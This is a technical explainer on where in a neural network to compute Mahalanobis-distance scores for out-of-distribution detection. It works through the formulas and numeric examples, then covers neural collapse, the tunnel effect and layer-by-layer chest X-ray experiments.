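# Which network layer to use for Mahalanobis-distance out-of-distribution detection

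## The Mahalanobis score and where in a network it can be measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. Inputs from the same source are in-distribution (ID). One of the simplest detectors for neural networks measures how far a new input lies from the training data, using a distance that P. C. Mahalanobis published in 1936. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) gave the detector the form that most later work follows. It applies the distance to the values a network computes on the way to its output, rather than to raw pixels. A network computes these values at many successive layers, so anyone using the detector has to choose one or more of them, and the choice often determines whether the detector works.

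### Layers, and confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier turns the pixels of a picture into a score for each class it knows, using a chain of layers that each compute new numbers from the previous layer's output. In a convolutional network, a layer's output is a feature map, a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Later layers usually have smaller grids and more channels. *FRODO* (Çallı, Murphy and colleagues, 2019), a method for rejecting unsuitable chest X-rays, uses feature maps from five depths of the network ResNet-50. The first has 112 × 112 positions and 64 channels, and the last has 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels.

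The last layer of features before the output is the penultimate layer. If $z$ is the list of numbers there, the classifier gives class $c$ the probability

$$P(c \mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_c^\top z+b_c)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_k^\top z+b_k)},$$

where training has fixed the weights $w_c$ and the offsets $b_c$. This is the softmax function. It compares the known classes with one another and has no way to express "none of these". Its confidence also grows with distance from the boundary between classes, whatever happens to lie out there. With two classes scoring 2 and 0, softmax gives the first 88%. Double every feature (and set the offsets to zero), so that the scores become 4 and 0, and the figure rises to 98%, although a feature vector twice as long may resemble nothing in the training set. In the slides for their conference talk, Lee and colleagues make the point with an animal classifier that is 99%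 confident, and argue that its answer means something only if the input is reasonably similar to the training samples.

A detector lets such a system abstain. It scores how unfamiliar the input is, and the system withholds the classifier's answer when the score exceeds a threshold. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) mentions calling a human, moving to a safe state, or declining to predict as possible responses. In medicine, Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, want the model to answer "I don't know" and pass the case to a human expert.

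### Building the score at one layer

Choose a layer and run an image through the network up to that point. The result is a feature map $h$ with $H \times W$ positions and $M$ channels. Average each channel over all positions:

$$z_m=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W}h_{ijm}.$$

This gives the pooled feature vector $z$, with one number per channel. Averaging discards where in the image a pattern occurred, but it makes the covariance matrix small enough to work with. The first ResNet-50 feature map above holds 802,816 numbers, and a covariance matrix over all of them would have more than 600 billion entries. After pooling, the matrix is 64 × 64.

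Next, run the whole training set through the same layers. For each class $c$ with $N_c$ training images, compute the mean vector $\mu_c$, and then a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features of all $N$ images scatter around the means of their own classes:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}z_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top .$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of training image $i$. Invert $\Sigma$, compute the squared distance from the new input to every class mean, and keep the smallest:

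$$D(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

That is the Mahalanobis score. Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so that a high value means a familiar input, and some formulas take the square root. At a single layer, the minus sign reverses the ranking of inputs and the square root leaves it unchanged. Two later refinements use the same basic calculation. One rescales the feature vectors to equal length, and the other, the relative Mahalanobis score, subtracts a distance that ignores the classes.

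The effect of the inverse covariance is easiest to see after rotating the axes so that the training features are uncorrelated. Let $\lambda_i$ be their variance along the $i$-th new axis and $a_i$ the input's displacement from the class mean along it. The squared distance is then $\sum_i a_i^2/\lambda_i$, an identity used in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025). A displacement of a given size therefore adds more to the distance along axes where the training data vary less.

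A small example shows how much this matters. Take a layer with only two channels, class A with its mean at (0, 0), class B with its mean at (4, 0), and the shared covariance

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both channels have variance 1, and they usually rise and fall together. Take two new inputs, P at (1, 1) and Q at (1, −1). Each is one standard deviation from the mean of A on each channel, a Euclidean distance of 1.41. For a displacement $(u,v)$ from a class mean, the formula reduces to $(u^2+v^2-1.8uv)/0.19$. For P it gives 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05, from A and about 81 from B, so P's score is 1.05. For Q it gives 3.8/0.19, which is 20, from A and about 24 from B, so Q's score is 20. If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, about 59% of the members of class A lie farther out than P, and only about one in 22,000 lies as far out as Q. Q scores higher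 because its channels deviate from the mean in opposite directions, which is rare in class A, although neither channel's value is unusual by itself.

Müller and Hein follow the usual practice in evaluations and set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the two-channel example, the threshold would be about 6, so the detector would accept P and reject Q.

### One covariance or one per class

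The formula above uses a single covariance for all classes, as do Lee and colleagues, Müller and Hein, Janiak and colleagues and *MahaVar* (2026), a recent variant of the detector. Others estimate a separate matrix for each class:

$$\Sigma_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top,\qquad D(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

*On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) both use this approach. The shared covariance matrix is the average of the class covariance matrices, weighted by class size, so the two versions agree when all classes have the same covariance.

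When the classes have different covariances, the choice between a shared matrix and separate ones can change whether the detector rejects an input. Suppose A keeps the covariance above but the two channels of B are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and the classes are equally large. Averaging the two covariances gives a shared matrix with 0.45 off the diagonal. This weakens the correlation that Q violates, so Q scores about 3.6, under the cut-off of 6, and the detector accepts it. With separate matrices, Q is 20 from A and 10 from B, so its score is the smaller distance, 10, and the detector rejects it.

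Real networks vary in how well the shared matrix fits. Müller and Hein measured how far the variances of single classes deviate from the shared ones, where 0 is perfect agreement, and got 0.26 for one image model (SwinV2-B) and 0.05 for another (a ViT-B/16). On one test set of unfamiliar images, the detector wrongly accepted 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the ViT-B/16. As expected, it did worse with the model whose shared matrix fit worse, but two models are not enough to isolate the cause, especially since SwinV2-B also had far more uneven feature lengths.

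A separate covariance matrix for each class fits better in principle but needs much more data. A covariance estimated from $n$ images has at most $n-1$ directions with any variance, so it has no inverse if the layer has $n$ channels or more. ImageNet-1K has roughly 1,200 training images per class, too few for a class matrix at the 2,048-channel end of ResNet-50. Even the shared matrix often lacks an inverse, and *Igeood* (2022), a paper on a related detector, substitutes a pseudo-inverse in its version of the Mahalanobis score. The pseudo-inverse ignores the directions in which the training features never vary, so a new input can differ from the training data along them without increasing its Mahalanobis distance.

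### Scores from different layers, and their sum

The Mahalanobis score can be computed at layers other than the last. Lee and colleagues took features at the end of every block (a group of consecutive layers), while Anthony and Kamnitsas took a separate vector after every operation. In a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and passes them through a series of similar blocks, the natural places to measure the score are the block outputs. *TrustMix* (2026), a method for keeping pretrained models reliable under distribution shift, uses all 12 blocks of a ViT-B/16 and the four main stages of its ResNet-18 and ResNet-152.

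The scores from these places are not on a common scale. For an input from class $c$, the expected squared distance to its own class mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\big]=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma)=M,$$

the number of channels. This holds for any distribution with that mean and covariance, Gaussian or not. (The distance to the *nearest* mean can only be equal or smaller, and estimation error pushes new inputs somewhat higher.) So a perfectly ordinary image scores around 64 at the first of the five ResNet-50 layers and around 2,048 at the last. The scatter changes too. For Gaussian features the squared distance has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2M}$, about 11 at the first layer and 64 at the last, which makes an excess of 100 over the average enormous at one end of the network and unremarkable at the other. A raw score of 500 means nothing until one knows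 the layer.

This matters as soon as anyone adds layers together. Lee and colleagues define the multi-layer score as a weighted sum,

$$D_{\text{multi}}(x)=\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell\,D_\ell(x),$$

where $D_\ell$ is the score at layer $\ell$ and $\alpha_\ell$ its weight. They fit the weights by logistic regression, a simple two-way classifier, on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images. A fitted weight can shrink a wide layer's score, or drop a useless layer by going to nearly zero. With equal weights the widest layers tend to dominate. Hong and colleagues describe a chest X-ray study that met this problem by dividing each layer's score by its number of channels. Anthony and Kamnitsas instead subtract the average score of the training images at that layer and divide by the standard deviation, which also corrects for the scatter.

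### Kinds of shift and measures of success

Under covariate shift, images look different from the training images but the classes are the same, while under semantic shift, the image shows a class that the model never learned. Hong and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on colour photographs of dogs and cats, for which a sketch of a dog is a covariate shift and a colour photograph of a frog is a semantic shift.

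Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the sketch. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry dog as in-distribution because the right answer is still "dog", so a detector that flags it makes an error. Hong and colleagues treat a covariate shift in a medical image as something to detect. A layer that is very sensitive to blur therefore looks good under Hong and colleagues' convention and bad under OpenOOD's.

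Benchmarks also sort OOD data by difficulty into near-OOD data, which resemble the training data, and far-OOD data, which clearly differ. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use other photographs of objects as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. The thousand classes of ImageNet-1K are too varied to separate near from far by content, so they grouped the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on each. Detectors therefore do better on far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K partly because of how the groups were defined.

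Two measures recur in the experiments. AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a random ID input, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. A detector can look much better on one measure than on the other. When Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as OOD data, plain softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 89.9% but had an FPR@95 of 67.5%, so it wrongly accepted about two thirds of the house numbers.

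Papers differ on which group is "positive". Lee and colleagues count ID inputs as positive, which matches the definition of FPR@95 just given, but they report its complement, the share of OOD inputs caught. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95, read literally, is the share of ID inputs falsely flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same either way.

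### Why the penultimate layer became the usual choice

Part of the reason is theoretical. If the penultimate features $z$ of each class follow a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ common to all classes, then by Bayes' rule the log-probability of class $c$ is, up to a constant, $-\tfrac12(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)+\log\pi_c$, where $\pi_c$ is the class's frequency. When the square is expanded, the term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ is the same for every class and cancels. This leaves a linear function of $z$ with weights $w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and bias $b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c$, which is exactly the softmax formula. The argument supports a shared covariance because the cancellation requires it, and the penultimate layer because that layer is the softmax's only input.

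This argument is weaker than it may look, because Gaussian features imply a softmax but the reverse does not hold. Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" be Gaussian. They found that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean, by Mahalanobis distance, classified about as accurately as the softmax. This supports the Gaussian assumption for familiar images, but it doesn't show where the features of unfamiliar images fall.

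The practical reason for using only the penultimate layer was probably more important. Fitting layer weights requires examples of OOD data, but a detector is meant for inputs that nobody collected in advance. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), a comparison of detectors across datasets, drops the weighted sum for this reason and keeps the penultimate features. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) avoids fitted weights for the same reason and tests both the penultimate layer alone and an unweighted sum of layer scores. Lee and colleagues had proposed fitting the weights on ID images with small adversarial changes to their pixels instead of on real OOD images. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) still includes that version next to the single-layer one. But *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) warns that weights fitted on one set of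 OOD images may not carry over to another. Using the penultimate layer alone requires no weights and only one covariance matrix.

Müller and Hein wrote in 2025 that the field had moved from using features at several depths to using only penultimate-layer features. The original method combined layers. Anthony and Kamnitsas argue from chest X-ray experiments that the penultimate layer, now the default, can be a poor choice.

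## Why depth changes what the score can detect

A made-up example with two layers shows how the Mahalanobis score at one depth can flag an image that the score at another depth misses. Suppose an early layer has a single channel that measures graininess, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 over the training images. A late layer has two uncorrelated channels, each with variance 1 within each class, and the two classes have means (10, 0) and (0, 10). In-distribution (ID) images then score about 1 on average at the early layer and about 2 at the late one, because the expected score equals the number of channels. If the features are Gaussian, thresholds of 3.8 at the early layer and 6.0 at the late one accept 95% of ID images.

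A grainy photograph of a known class might have a value of 1.5 on the early channel, five standard deviations above the mean. This adds 25 to the squared distance, so the early detector rejects the image. If the layers in between smooth the grain away, the late features still lie near (10, 0) and the late detector accepts it. A clean photograph of a class the network never learned has ordinary graininess, so the early detector accepts it. But if its late features fall at (5, 5), halfway between the two centres, they are five standard deviations from each centre on both channels. The late score is then 25 + 25 = 50, and the late detector rejects the image.

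| Image | Early score (threshold 3.8) | Late score (threshold 6.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph, known class | about 1 | about 2 |
| Grainy photograph, known class | 25 | about 2 |
| Clean photograph, new class | about 1 | 50 |

The late column depends on where the two unusual images land. If some grain survived and moved the known-class image from (10, 0) to (7, 0), its late score would be 9 and the late detector would reject it too. If the new-class image landed at (9.5, 0.5), its score would be only 0.5, and about 78% of the nearest class's genuine members would score higher. Whether a real network behaves like the table therefore depends on what its layers discard and how training changes the features that remain.

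### No layer adds information

Each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before, by a fixed rule. Write $h_\ell$ for the full feature map at layer $\ell$ and $h_{\ell+1}=f(h_\ell)$ for the next one. Any detector at layer $\ell+1$ amounts to a set $B$ of feature maps that it rejects. Someone with access only to layer $\ell$ can apply $f$ and then check whether the result falls in $B$, which rejects exactly the same inputs:

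$$P\big(h_{\ell+1}\in B\big)=P\big(h_\ell\in f^{-1}(B)\big),$$

for ID and OOD data alike. Every detector available at the later layer is therefore available at the earlier one, and the AUROC of the best possible detector can't rise with depth. This is a form of the data-processing inequality. It is a proof and needs no assumption about the images or the training.

The proof has two conditions that matter in practice. First, the earlier layer must carry everything the later one uses. In a residual network such as ResNet-50, a skip connection carries a block's input around the convolutions inside the block, so the argument holds from one block's output to the next but not from a convolution inside a block to the layers after it. Second, the proof applies to full feature maps, while the usual detector works on pooled feature vectors. The pooled vector at layer $\ell+1$ is not a function of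 the pooled vector at layer $\ell$, because averaging discards positional information that the network still uses. Pooled vectors can therefore become more informative with depth, even for an ideal detector.

The Mahalanobis score is also far from an ideal detector, since it depends only on class means and covariances. A difference between two groups that lies elsewhere in their distributions is invisible to it, and a later layer can turn such a difference into one of means. Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020), in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, analyse an extreme case in which all the classes are Gaussian with mean zero and differ only in their covariances. The class means coincide, so distance to a class mean can't tell the classes apart. Now apply a ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a Gaussian channel with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$,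 the average afterwards is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z,0)]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.40\,\sigma .$$

Before the ReLU, a channel with standard deviation 1 in one class and 3 in the other had a mean of 0 in both. After it, the means are 0.40 and 1.20. The ReLU turned a difference in spread into a difference in means, which the score can use, without adding any information.

Zarka and colleagues measure the separation of the class means with the Fisher ratio, the average squared Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean to the class means. In the two-layer example, this ratio is 50 at the late layer, the same as the score of the new class at (5, 5), which sits at the overall mean. They prove that a ReLU never lowers the ratio if the filters before it are invertible and come in pairs of opposite sign, because $\max(u,0)-\max(-u,0)=u$ lets a linear map recover the input. They also trained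 a single such layer on CIFAR-10, using a ReLU with a small threshold. The Fisher ratio rose from 6.7 for raw pixels to 16, and the error of a linear classifier fell from 60.5% to 26.5%. These results are for known classes and don't directly measure how well the layer separates out-of-distribution inputs.

The score is less sensitive at later layers because they have more channels, which makes the scores of ordinary images vary more. If the grain channel from the example sits among 63 ordinary channels, as at the first ResNet-50 layer, the grainy photograph's excess of 24 is about two standard deviations of the total score. Among 2,047 ordinary channels, as at the last layer, the same excess is less than half a standard deviation.

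*Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) simulates two Gaussian ID classes and an OOD cluster eight standard deviations from the nearer one. With 1,000 training points per class and 2,000 dimensions, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 50%, while a detector that compares local densities stayed above 80%. Part of this loss comes from the number of dimensions alone. Even with the true covariance, a shift of eight adds only 64 to a squared distance with a standard deviation of about 63, giving an AUROC of roughly 76%. The rest comes from estimation, since 2,000 points can't determine a covariance matrix in 2,000 dimensions. With 10,000 points per class, the Mahalanobis score came close to the other detector. So a late layer can do badly because it has many dimensions and few training points, regardless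 of what its features represent.

### Shrinking a signal does not hide it

It is tempting to explain the late layer's failure on grainy images by saying that the network suppresses grain on the way up. Suppression alone isn't enough. Suppose a layer applies an invertible linear map, $z'=Az+b$. The class means become $A\mu_c+b$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. With $\delta=z-\mu_c$, the new squared distance is

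$$(A\delta)^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(A\delta)=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

which is the old one. If a layer divides the grain channel by 1,000, the grainy photograph deviates by 0.0005 instead of 0.5, but the standard deviation is now 0.0001 and the distance is still 25. The Euclidean distance doesn't have this property. Zarka and colleagues prove a related result for the Fisher ratio, which also stays the same under any invertible linear map.

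To see what does hide a signal, it helps to write the distance another way:

$$\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta=\max_{w}\frac{(w^\top\delta)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

Each $w$ is a weighted combination of the channels, and the fraction is the squared number of standard deviations by which the input deviates on that combination. The Mahalanobis distance is the largest such deviation, in standard deviations, over all combinations. A linear layer that keeps fewer combinations leaves a smaller set to maximize over, so the distance cannot increase.

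Suppose the grain channel $a$ sits next to an unrelated channel $b$ with standard deviation 0.5, on which the grainy photograph is exactly average. If the next layer computes both $a+b$ and $a-b$, the distance is still 25 despite the mixing, because adding the two outputs recovers $a$. If the next layer computes only $a+b$, the variance along that direction is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 and the distance drops to 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96. The grain shifts this output as much as it shifted $a$, but the shift is now small relative to the ordinary variation in $b$, and there is no second output to cancel that variation.

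Variation in the training data can have the same effect without any change to the network. If the training set contains images with all degrees of grain, so that the standard deviation of the grain channel is 0.5 instead of 0.1, a reading of 1.5 adds 1 to the distance instead of 25. An early layer is sensitive only to aspects of image quality that stay fairly constant across the training images. A hospital that trains on images from one scanner will get a narrower early-layer distribution than one that trains on images from ten.

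Nonlinear steps can also lose a signal. A ReLU maps every negative number to zero, so a shift that moves a channel from −1 to −3 disappears. Averaging over positions can lose a signal too, because different feature maps can have the same average. The exact invariance above also assumes exact arithmetic and an invertible covariance. Software that treats very small variances as zero, such as a pseudo-inverse with a cut-off, can drop a direction that the network shrank enough, even though the formula would have kept it.

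### What averaging removes before a ReLU

A convolution slides a small filter across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results. Let $w_{m,k,o}$ be the weight of output channel $m$ for input channel $k$ at offset $o$ within the filter, $b_m$ the channel's constant, and $\bar x_k$ the average of input channel $k$ over the image. Averaging the output over all positions gives, apart from effects at the borders and of skipped positions,

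$$\bar h_m\approx\sum_k\Big(\sum_o w_{m,k,o}\Big)\bar x_k+b_m .$$

A filter's average output depends only on the sum of its weights and the image's average channel values. At the first convolution of a colour network, the input channels are red, green and blue, so all 64 pooled numbers are nearly linear functions of three averages. A Mahalanobis score computed there measures little more than whether the image's mean colour is unusual.

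Averaging a linear filter's output can hide edges, and applying a ReLU before averaging can make them detectable. If one row of pixels alternates between 0 and 1 and another is 0.5 throughout, both have the same mean. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives +1, −1, +1, −1 on the striped row and zeros on the grey one, so both outputs average to 0. After a ReLU, the striped row gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which averages to 0.5, while the grey row stays at 0. The pooled channel now reflects the number and strength of edges where brightness increases from left to right.

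Random noise behaves the same way. On a flat part of an image, noise with standard deviation $s$ makes the output of a filter with weight vector $w$ fluctuate around its usual value with standard deviation $s\lVert w\rVert$. These fluctuations average out before the ReLU, but if the usual value is zero, the average after the ReLU is about $0.40\,s\lVert w\rVert$, by the same formula as before. The grain channel in the two-layer example is one such channel. Blur instead weakens edges, which lowers the averages of channels that respond to them.

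The pooled output of a deeper convolution is also nearly a linear function of its pooled input. By the argument about linear maps, the squared distance can't increase there, and it stays the same if the map is invertible. In a plain chain of convolutions and ReLUs, the pooled score can become sensitive to new properties of the image only at the nonlinear steps. This is consistent with the chest X-ray experiments in which Anthony and Kamnitsas generally found a higher AUROC after a ReLU than after the convolution and batch normalisation before it.

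The Mahalanobis scores just before and just after a batch normalisation step should be identical. During training, batch normalisation rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch, but at test time it uses fixed values saved from training. It then maps a channel $h$ to $\gamma(h-m)/s+\beta$ with four constants, which is an invertible linear map as long as $\gamma$ is not zero. This map gives the same result whether it comes before or after averaging. If an experiment finds a difference between the two scores, the likely cause is the numerical treatment of the covariance.

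### Neural collapse

Everything so far holds for any weights, but training a classifier adds a pattern called neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears in the penultimate features when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. The features of each class contract towards the class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and point as far apart as possible, so that with $C$ classes the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(C-1)$. For ten classes, the angle is about 96°.

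Real networks only approach this arrangement. *MahaVar* points out that perfect collapse is rare in practice and needs at least $C-1$ feature dimensions, so a ViT-B with 768 penultimate channels can't reach it for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The broad pattern still appears in the ResNet-18 networks that *MahaVar* examines, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In these networks, an ID image typically lies close to one class mean and far from all the others, while OOD images tend to lie comparatively far from all of them. The clean photograph at (5, 5) in the example is an exaggerated version of this pattern.

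In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured how neural collapse develops with depth. They trained a six-layer fully connected network, a VGG11 and a ResNet18 on five image datasets, and at each layer computed the spread within classes and the angles between class means. The within-class spread fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the angles kept widening up to the last layer. CIFAR-100 was an exception, with no significant drop in within-class spread over training. All the measurements were on training images, so they don't show how tightly new images of the same classes cluster.

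*On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also reports that collapse seems to increase with depth in convolutional and fully connected networks. There are proofs too, but for simplified models. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that in networks without ReLUs, the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance falls at least geometrically from layer to layer. It also plots the decay in networks with ReLUs, where the theorem doesn't apply. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) proves a steady fall in within-class variability for a model that treats the features as free variables instead of as the output of earlier layers.

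The ratio in the theorem can fall without changing a Mahalanobis detector's output, because Mahalanobis scores are invariant to invertible linear maps. In the late layer of the example, the total within-class variance is 2 and the between-class variance is 50. The direction (1, −1) separates the classes, and along (1, 1) there is only within-class scatter. A further layer that divides everything along (1, 1) by ten cuts the within-class variance to 1.01 and roughly halves the ratio, but leaves every Mahalanobis score unchanged.

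The Fisher ratio doesn't change under such maps, so it is the better guide. Zarka and colleagues describe neural collapse as appearing through a considerable rise in the Fisher ratio during training. That rise does change Mahalanobis distances. If the class centres in the example stayed put and the standard deviation halved in every direction, the new class at (5, 5) would score 200 instead of 50. Neural collapse should therefore make late layers better at rejecting inputs that fall between the classes.

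It does nothing for an unfamiliar input that falls on a class. Researchers call this failure feature collapse, meaning that a network gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as a familiar one. It differs from neural collapse, which describes only where the training images go and doesn't constrain other inputs. A network that learns to separate cars from cats may need little more than a feature for wheels, and a lorry has wheels too. The lorry would then land near the centre of the cars, like the new class at (9.5, 0.5), and no threshold at that layer could separate the two. Training that removes differences within a class could plausibly also remove the differences between that class and similar unknown ones, but this is a conjecture that the theorems above don't address.

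### The tunnel effect

The closest thing to a measurement of what late layers discard comes from work on transfer, the reuse of a trained network's features for a different task. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) kept their trained networks fixed and trained a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the features of each layer. The probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy at layer 7 of a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, and at layer 20 of a ResNet-34. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel, and they found that the tunnel mostly compresses what the extractor has built. In the VGG and fully connected networks, the number of directions with appreciable variance fell to roughly the number of classes.

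They then trained probes to recognise ten CIFAR-100 classes from the features of networks trained only on CIFAR-10. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell through the remaining layers along with the number of directions. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels.

This would explain poor detection at the penultimate layer, but the experiment differs from Mahalanobis detection in two ways. First, Masarczyk and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" to refer to accuracy on another dataset. A probe has to separate the unfamiliar classes from one another, whereas a detector only has to separate them from the familiar ones. If every CIFAR-100 image mapped to a single point far from all the CIFAR-10 classes, the probe would do no better than chance, but the detector would be perfect.

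The other gap is that they count a direction only if its variance exceeds a thousandth of the largest one. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance along every direction, so a direction left out of the count can still contribute fully to the score. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) tested the low-variance directions in the 512 penultimate features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, after sorting the directions by how much the training images vary along them. A classifier using only the nine highest-variance directions, which hold about 70% of the variance, reached 94.1% accuracy, as good as using all 512. A classifier using only the other 503 reached 20.5%.

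The order reversed for detection. With house numbers as the OOD data, the distance from the overall mean along the 503 small directions gave an AUROC of 93.94%, against 93.92% with all directions. A Mahalanobis score using class means and only the nine largest directions reached 88.09%. The house numbers varied more than the CIFAR-10 images along directions that the classifier hardly uses, and dividing by the tiny training variance made that difference detectable. Even the last layer still contained the information needed for detection, at least for this pair of datasets. House numbers are a far-OOD case, and Kamoi and Kobayashi's result doesn't guarantee that the small directions would also separate CIFAR-10 from a similar set of object photographs.

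Later work also found the tunnel to be less general than the original experiments suggested. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks and compared the probe accuracy at the penultimate layer with that at the best layer, averaged over eight other datasets. In 39 networks the penultimate layer kept less than 80% of the best accuracy, which they class as a strong tunnel, and in four it kept at least 95%. The conditions of training made a large difference:

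| What Harun and colleagues compared | Share of the best layer's accuracy left at the penultimate layer |
|---|---|
| Without random cropping and flipping of training images | 64% |
| With random cropping and flipping | 78% |
| VGG variant with 17 layers | 69% |
| VGG variant with 11 layers | 89% |

The tunnel also weakened with more training classes, even when the total number of images stayed at 10,000, and with higher-resolution images. Networks trained on CIFAR always had a tunnel. Among eight widely used models pretrained on ImageNet-1K, most had none, and the two ResNet-50 models had weak ones. Harun and colleagues suggest that this is probably why many OOD detectors that work on CIFAR fail on larger images. They did not run detectors, so this is an inference, but it is a good reason not to reuse a layer chosen on a CIFAR network for an ImageNet model.

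The simple account of early and late layers is still unsettled, and experiments with detectors other than the Mahalanobis score give conflicting results. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) proposes that high-level features are tuned to separate the classes while low-level features describe the data in general. In its ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the same early layer gave the lowest detection error for every OOD dataset, including Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a set of scene photographs. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) also used CIFAR-10, with a VGG-16, but found that the last two detectors caught most of the Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images. Its early detectors responded more to colour and texture, and its late ones to objects and scenes. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate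 Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise found that corruptions were easiest to detect in the initial layers and new classes, on average, towards the end.

Different training can remove the advantage of earlier layers. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) studies CLIP-type models, which learn from images paired with text instead of a fixed list of classes. In two of its vision transformers, AUROC rose consistently with depth. Across the models it tested, the best single intermediate layer improved on the last one only marginally and inconsistently. This may be because varied training data leave less for a tunnel to compress, as Harun and colleagues found for classifiers. However, *Mysteries of the Deep* did not use the Mahalanobis score, and Harun and colleagues did not test CLIP.

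## Layer-by-layer experiments in medical imaging

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) ran the most direct test of how the best layer depends on the shift. They trained classifiers on chest X-rays, computed a separate Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network, and measured how well each score detected several kinds of unfamiliar scan. The best place to compute the score differed from one kind of scan to the next, and the penultimate layer did little better than guessing on both of the real shifts they tried.

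The experiments used two standard convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public dataset. Each operation in a network counts as a module: a convolution, a batch normalisation, a ReLU, the addition at the end of a skip connection, a pooling step, or the flattening before the output. After each module, a mean and a covariance matrix per class were fitted to the pooled feature vectors. The classifier stayed the same throughout, so any difference between two scores comes from where in the network they were measured.

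### Grey squares and a white ring

The first experiments used a ResNet18 trained on 90% of the scans to distinguish cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) from pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung). The other 10% served as ID test images, and copies of them with an artificial object added at a random place served as OOD images. The two test groups therefore contain the same patients and differ only in the added object.

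The first object was a grey square covering 10%, 7.5% or 5% of the image. Larger squares were easier to detect, and detection was better at earlier layers than at later ones. The AUROC was poor at the penultimate layer.

Because each channel is averaged over positions, a square that covers a fraction $f$ of the positions and changes a channel by $d$ at each of them changes the pooled value by $fd$, and the squared distance grows with $f^2$. Halving the area from 10% to 5% cuts the extra squared distance to a quarter. This holds best in early layers, because deeper in the network each position depends on a wide area of the image, so a square affects more positions than it covers.

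Detection of a white ring peaked at a different network depth than detection of the square. Both objects are covariate shifts because neither changes the diagnosis, so knowing that a shift was covariate was not enough to identify the best layer for detecting it.

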